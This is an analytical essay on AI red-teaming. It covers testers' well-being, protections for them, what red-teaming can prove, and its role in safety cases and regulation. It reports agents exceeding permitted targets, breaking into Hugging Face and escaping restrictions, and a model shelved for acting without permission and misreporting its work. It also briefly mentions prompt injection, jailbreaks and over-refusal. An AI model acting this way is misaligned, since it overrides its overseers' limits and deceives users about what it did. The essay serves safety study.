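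The main first-hand evidence on red-teamers' well-being comes from a study that included few of them. Of the 67 people who completed its survey, nine did red-teaming, and five of them also moderated or labelled content. Seven of the 22 interviewees did some red-teaming. The researchers recruited people through technology companies, contractors and personal referrals, so they may have missed workers with the worst conditions.

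Among all respondents, those who spent more hours a week on such material slept worse, with a correlation of 0.36. The correlation was stronger for hours worked at a stretch, at 0.43, but that accounts for only about 18% of the variation in sleep. Nobody measured the workers' sleep before they took the job, and long hours can disrupt anyone's sleep. On average, respondents rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" and said that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on the material, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40.

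Other evidence points to milder effects on red-teamers. In workshops the researchers held with 14 content workers to check their findings, moral injury was among the three problems participants were least inclined to recognise. However, only one of the 14 identified as an AI tester, and moderators have less reason to feel responsible for what they see. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise generally felt positive about their tasks. They chose their own topics, which may have helped, and anyone who hated the work could stop.

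### The comparison with content moderators

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break the rules. Researchers have studied them for much longer than red-teamers and have documented anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among moderators. Both jobs involve repeated exposure to violence, hatred and abuse, often under confidentiality agreements. But while moderators review what other people have made, a red-teamer may have to think like a harasser, plan what he would do and then judge the result.

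Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red-teamers' active role brings additional risks. They cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD, even after researchers accounted for how much violence the veterans had seen. The comparison is weak, because red-teamers hurt nobody and know they are talking to a program.

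Pendse and colleagues answer this objection with an experiment by Slater and others, who used virtual reality to repeat Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker when she communicated only by text, but still above its starting level. This makes it plausible that a conversation with a chatbot could upset a tester, but it doesn't show that the upset lasts or builds up over months of work.

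Pendse and colleagues sometimes go further than their sources. They write that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues had written only that people could feel worse. The risk justifies precautions, but this evidence does not yet show how many red-teamers suffer lasting harm.

### Who bears the burden

A permanent employee who finds the work distressing can usually see a counsellor at the company's expense, but a contractor may not have this benefit. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues reported access to professional support, though one of their interviewees said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors". Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support an organiser chooses to provide. Confidentiality agreements may leave testers unsure what they can tell a friend or a doctor, and testers who complain in public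 could lose their next contract.

The work can also place an unfair burden on people from minority groups. Teams want them because they notice harms that others miss, but they may then spend the day reading insults about themselves. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team should not consist entirely of white men, and that repeated exposure to such material could have a long-term effect on the people it targets. Ahmad and colleagues also consider psychological harm especially concerning for marginalised groups.

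In the STAR study, outsiders were about as good at provoking the model as members of the targeted group, so a team could reduce this burden by having outsiders write the attacks and asking members only to judge a sample of the answers. Members would still have to read some offensive material, but they would not have to invent it.

### Protections in use

Many employers offer counselling, but not everyone uses it. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 72% of all respondents had used professional support, compared with five of the nine red-teamers. People who used it rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5 on average. One interviewee liked group sessions because others described the same experiences. Another called individual sessions a waste because the rules did not allow discussion of problems outside work.

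Low use of counselling doesn't necessarily mean that people are well. Nobody consulted the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON contest, which the organisers took as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may stay away because of stigma or because they don't recognise that they need help. Content moderators have also told researchers that they feared a counsellor would report them to their employer, or that what they described would traumatise the counsellor.

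Talking to colleagues may help. Pendse and colleagues report that in a study of content moderators by Spence and others, those who talked to colleagues had less distress. Those with access to mental health services also had less distress, but using the services made no significant difference. This finding is not a good reason to withdraw counselling, because people in greater distress may be more likely to seek help, which would hide any benefit.

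Some protections change the task itself. Content workers can blur images, mute sound or slow a video down, and the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed rated speed controls the most useful of these tools, at 4.1 out of 5. These tools don't help with text. Some red-teamers instead worked from a prepared list of prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have come up with them. A list spares testers from having to invent cruel prompts, but it also keeps them from following up on an interesting answer. A team that used only lists would be running a benchmark. It makes more sense to use lists for known harms and have testers write their own prompts to look for new ones.

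Organisers can warn people about the material, let them choose or refuse topics, and encourage breaks. Gillespie and colleagues list these measures but want researchers to test how well they work. They also point out that monitoring testers' moods can turn into workplace surveillance. An employer may prefer not to measure distress, because bad results could expose it to legal claims.

### Protections borrowed from other jobs

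Pendse and colleagues looked for ideas in four professions whose members face similar strains. They have not tested these ideas on red-teamers:

| Part of the work | Comparable profession | Proposal for red teams |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | Step out of the role after each session and discuss it with others |
| Anticipating one harm after another | Therapists | Vary each person's assignments |
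| Recording disturbing results | War photographers | Learn one's own signs of stress and cut exposure when they appear |
| Doing it again the next day | Content moderators | Pay experienced peers to offer support, and tell testers what their findings changed |

Actors step out of a role through a practice called de-roling. It may involve moving to a different room, which is little use to someone who works alone at home. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest that remote testers use a separate username or computer profile for attacks and close it to mark the end of the role, which would be easy to try.

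In the war photographers' method, a tester writes down in advance how stress usually affects her behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body. If she knows she drinks more or sleeps badly after a difficult week, she may notice the problem before it gets worse. The method depends on her being able to stop, and a contractor who is paid only for the days she tests may recognise every sign and carry on.

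Pendse and colleagues also propose a professional body that works across companies, as actors' unions do. It could bargain for paid time to recover after sessions and arrange health insurance for people on short contracts. It might also give testers somewhere to talk about how the work affects them without revealing the flaws they have found. This proposal would help contractors more than the others would, but it would take a long time to set up, and companies have less reason to welcome it than measures such as giving testers a new username.

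Zhang and colleagues make eight recommendations, including adjustable tools, continuing training and clear career paths. Workers in their workshops generally approved of them but saw practical difficulties. One liked the idea of career events but said they would probably not go, because attending would reduce the production hours their employer counted. Managers may therefore have to change how they measure productivity first.

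## What red-teaming contributes to safety research

Red-teaming gives safety researchers facts about how particular models fail. Companies and governments often also want a reason to believe that a model is safe enough to release. Reaching that conclusion takes several further steps, and red-teaming alone can't supply the evidence for most of them.

### What one failure can prove

A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists. If a developer claims that nobody can get sexual pictures out of its image generator, one such picture disproves the claim, even if the tester needed 5,000 attempts. The "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E's block were a counterexample, and so was UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's filters. We can't tell from either how often criminals will succeed, but developers can test their next defences against both.

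Red-teamers can also discover a kind of failure that nobody was measuring. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues credit red-teamers with the discovery. OpenAI had recruited more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages and worked in four phases between March and June 2024. The ten in the first phase tested an early version in single exchanges, while the 65 in the last phase talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app.

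Most of OpenAI's other tests could not have detected the imitation, because they usually scored only the words of the model's answers, which would be the same in any voice. The company had made these tests by using software to read questions from existing written tests aloud to the model.

OpenAI then trained the model to use a few preset voices created with actors. It also added a classifier that monitors the model's speech and stops it if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier detected every meaningful change of voice. About 4% of its alarms were false in English, and 5% in other languages. The share of false alarms is probably higher in ordinary use, where real imitations are rarer. OpenAI acknowledges that the model still has the weakness, so the product's safety depends on the classifier.

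Open-ended testing seems to find flaws that other methods miss. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and the 2023 DEF CON contest. In all six, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic evaluations had apparently missed.

Some findings open new research problems. Feffer and colleagues describe an attack by Nasr and others that made ChatGPT output some of its training data. A developer can block that attack, but the memorised text is still in the model, so researchers also need ways to keep private text out of the model in the first place. Another problem is over-refusal. Röttger and others found models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

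### The model OpenAI held back

None of the six exercises led a developer to cancel a release. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own red team may never recommend cancelling, because of its conflicting interests, and that outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. Their sample may exaggerate the problem, because they found the exercises through public reports and news stories, which are unlikely to mention a model that a company quietly dropped. The organisers of the DEF CON contest also had no say over any release.

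In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. The model had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company held it back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

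According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also less "lazy" when a task got hard. These behaviors may be related, since a model that persists through obstacles may also push through a restriction. OpenAI had to weigh the added persistence against the safety problems.

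Little is public about the tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them.

OpenAI's tests of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggest what they may have been like. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations of whether the model respects warnings, whether it leaves a decoy alone while working on difficult hacking problems, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the permitted target. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards,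 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

If the two evaluations of GPT-6.1 Astra were like this, they were probably not red-teaming. To say that one model did worse than another, OpenAI must have given both comparable tests and scored the results, which is how a benchmark works. Red-teamers may have helped write the scenarios, and other people at OpenAI may have searched freely for flaws in the model, but neither appears in the public accounts. The decision is therefore good evidence that safety testing can stop a release, but weaker evidence that red-teaming can.

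OpenAI also had reasons for caution that another company might lack. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and its agents' break-ins had put it under scrutiny. The delay was short, too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the next version's launch to 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The article covers the new model's prices and its scores on professional work, but not whether OpenAI had corrected the faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

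### From finding flaws to calling a model safe

People who cite red-teaming as a reason to trust a released model assume that the testers found the serious flaws, and that these resemble what real users and attackers will encounter. They also assume that the developer's fixes work on variations of each flaw, and that any flaws the testers missed are rare. If all of this is true, the remaining risk may be acceptable.

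The remaining harm over a year can be written as

$$R = \sum_{i \in F} n_i h_i (1-r_i) \; + \sum_{j \in M} n_j h_j$$

$F$ is the set of flaws the testers found, and $M$ is the set they missed. For each flaw, $n$ is the number of times it would cause harm in a year if it were not repaired, $h$ is the harm done each time, and $r$ is the share of those cases that the repair prevents.

Suppose a chatbot has a known flaw that would produce 1,000 harmful answers a year, and a repair stops 95% of them, leaving 50. A flaw that the testers missed produces only ten a year, but each does 100 times as much damage. The missed flaw then does 20 times as much harm as what remains of the known one. Nobody can calculate the total remaining harm for a real model, because that would require a list of the flaws testers missed. A red team's findings are direct evidence only about the harm remaining from the flaws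 it found.

### Which harms the testers look for

Testers are more likely to find serious flaws if they are told which flaws count as serious. Feffer and colleagues object that companies and officials often leave this open. Biden's executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times but defined it only loosely. In the exercises the researchers studied, broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. As a result, some of Anthropic's crowdworkers kept repeating an easy attack.

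Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Nineteen dealt only with harms the team considers unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private data, and the rest covered both kinds or neither. The team concludes that researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some contexts.

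The sorting is debatable, however, because it puts bomb-making instructions in the disputed group and phishing material in the other, yet a company might want a sample phishing email to train its staff. Papers are also a poor guide to how companies spend their testing hours. The complaint about vague aims is stronger, and organisers can address it. Feffer and colleagues list questions to answer before a test, including why this flaw matters more than others and how much risk is acceptable. A pharmacy testing a chatbot could decide in advance to block the launch over a wrong dose for a child but not over a rude reply.

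Someone still has to choose what goes on the list. Gillespie and colleagues point out that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. They compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms asked their own employees to judge posts. The employees relied on gut feeling, and the platforms often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. The essay is based on this comparison and the researchers' earlier work. They did no new study of red teams, and they note that outsiders have little opportunity to do one.

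Recruiting testers from many backgrounds, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, makes it more likely that somebody notices a harm, but the company still decides whether that harm breaks its rules. Ahmad and colleagues accept that more work is needed to bring the public's views into such decisions.

More testing won't resolve every disagreement about priorities. Gillespie and colleagues complain that many red teams care more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about harms people already suffer. Someone who thinks an AI system might help start a pandemic would want the opposite emphasis. The two sides could accept every finding in a red team's report and still disagree about whether the team had looked for the serious flaws.

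### How closely a test resembles real use

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. It proposes that red teams examine all seven stages of a system's life: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For example, they would ask at the first stage whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the last what happens to people who relied on the old system when a company moves them to a new one.

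The objection is strongest where a failure depends on several parts interacting. Suppose a red team tests a travel assistant in spring, when it can only recommend flights. A prompt injection gets it to recommend a bad one, and the team rates the flaw as minor. In summer the company lets the assistant buy tickets. The model has not changed, but the same attack now costs customers money. In a system with several agents, each may behave well alone but badly when it acts on another's mistake. The paper also recommends that testers consider slower effects, such as people trusting a system so much that they stop checking its work.

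The paper proposes a framework but does not test it, so we don't know how many failures a seven-stage review would prevent or what it would cost. It also acknowledges that practices from computer security may not transfer well to AI. A company with a limited budget might do better to test the finished product thoroughly than to review all seven stages briefly.

Even testing the finished product leaves gaps. OpenAI warns that its synthetic questions for GPT-4o may not have reflected the tone of real voices, background noise or people talking over one another. The testers with the phone app could cover some of this, but 65 people cannot reproduce how millions will use a product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends monitoring after release because earlier testing cannot anticipate every problem. This is a sensible reply to the objection, but it weakens the original argument, because if a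 company has to keep watching for failures after release, its tests were not enough to establish that the model was safe.

### Whether a repair covers more than the reported case

A fix that stops one prompt may leave close variants working, and the two published results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to tell whether a fix holds more widely. In OpenAI's own simulated test, the model never went beyond the permitted target, a great improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that UK AISI, which also used simulations, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

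The two results don't contradict each other, because the models faced different situations. Some of the increase may also reflect ability, since a more capable model can complete attacks that a weaker one would fail at. Still, the 0% did not prove that GPT-6 Astra respects its limits. Later that month, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authority well enough to be released, so a developer can't assume that one version's good behaviour will carry over to the next.

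The GPT-4o repair has a better chance of generalising because the classifier compares the system's output voice with the approved one, whatever caused the change. Even with its perfect test score, the classifier could still miss some cases. By the rule of three, catching all of 300 test cases would still allow a miss rate of about 1%, and new kinds of audio could be harder. Few other failures are as easy to define. To tell whether an agent has lied about its work, for example, a monitor needs information about what the agent did and what an honest summary would have included.

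Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has repaired a flaw. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to jailbreak research were mostly muted and that many reported flaws persisted. Nasr and others warned OpenAI about their attack on ChatGPT and published it 90 days later. Only after publication, the company made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it. The new terms may deter some users but did not change the model. This evidence is from 2024 or earlier, and Anthropic has since set a better example by publishing work on its filters. Outsiders still depend on companies to publish such details to learn whether repairs generalise.

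### How much the testers missed

Testers can miss a flaw that will appear often once the public uses the model. If a flaw appears in one conversation in 100,000, a team that holds 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the public then holds ten million conversations a day, the flaw will appear about 100 times a day. When testers find no failures, they can put an upper limit on how common failures are, but only for the kinds of input they sampled.

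Two teams working separately can produce a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one finds $n_1$ flaws, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The overlap between two red teams' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15. If ten are the same, the estimate is 30 flaws in all. The teams have found 25 different ones, so about five remain undiscovered. If only five are the same, the estimate rises to 60, and about 30 remain.

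The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, two teams that have read the same papers will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate. A developer can check this by planting flaws, as in an auditing game, and measuring what share its testers find, though planted flaws may differ from natural ones.

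Neither method measures how serious the undiscovered flaws are. Even one might be unacceptable in a model that could help someone build a weapon, while a few undiscovered ways to make a customer-service chatbot swear hardly matter.

### Who controls the evidence

The company with the most to gain from a release usually chooses the testers, the version they see and the harms they look for. It also decides what to publish. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no organiser gave the full cost. Companies have a good reason to withhold working attacks, but it doesn't apply to the hours spent, the cost or a list of untested areas, all of which would help a reader judge the result.

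This is the basis for Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They consider red-teaming valuable and accept that companies may do good work in private. They object to companies and officials who offer red-teaming, in its present vague form, as an answer to every risk. A company could announce that it has red-teamed a model, say nothing about what it found or fixed, and still get credit for being careful.

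Companies have a commercial motive to take the testing seriously. Gillespie and colleagues observe that business customers want predictable chatbots, and a company that could provide them might capture the market. They mention a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada liable for a false claim its chatbot had made to a customer. But this motive is strongest for failures that hurt the buyer. If a fraudster uses a voice model to imitate someone's daughter, the victim may never have been a customer of the company that made the model.

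Ahmad and colleagues say that independent testers can reduce real and perceived conflicts of interest. Outside testers are less independent if the company chooses them and can redact their report, as Anthropic did with METR's and OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

### The EU's testing duty and safety cases

Governments have nevertheless given red-teaming an official role. Biden's order, since revoked, required developers to share with the government the results of all red-team safety tests on models that posed a serious risk to national security or public health. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the testing itself for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could affect public health, security or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup>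 calculations.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The Act gives red-teaming as an example. Developers must give the authorities their documentation on request, but they don't have to publish it in full. The Act also sets no pass mark, such as a minimum number of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, so a developer can meet the requirement and still have a dangerous model. The same developers must also assess and reduce risks in other ways, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

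Company policies rely more directly on red-teaming as evidence of safety. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Mint, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in secure systems and attack them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI still released it, with safeguards. Once a company accepts that a model could do serious harm, its case for release depends on the safeguards, and much of the evidence that they work comes from people trying to break them.

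A safety case sets out this reasoning in full. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers and government institutes have begun to adapt the method. A reviewer can then challenge each step. Red-teaming would support some of the steps, but each needs other evidence as well:

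| Step in the safety case | Evidence from red-teaming | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers looked for the serious harms | The areas covered and the testers' expertise | A threat model and pass mark fixed before the test, preferably with outsiders' help |
| The test resembled real use | Results from the finished product | Records of incidents and misuse after a limited release |
| The repairs generalise | Known attacks no longer work | New attacks by people who did not help to design the repair |
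| The testers missed little | The number of varied attempts without a success | The overlap between independent teams, and the share of planted flaws they found |

A company that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that its model meets. Ahmad and colleagues, who describe OpenAI's own practice, call for outsiders to set thresholds and for someone to be accountable for the risks that testers discover. OpenAI chose the cautious course when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was applying its own standard, and nobody outside the company could have required it to do so.

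A safety case also needs an expiry condition, because a result for one version may not hold for the next, or for the same model with new tools. If the developer relies on monitoring to catch what the tests missed, it must show that people can act on an alert in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.
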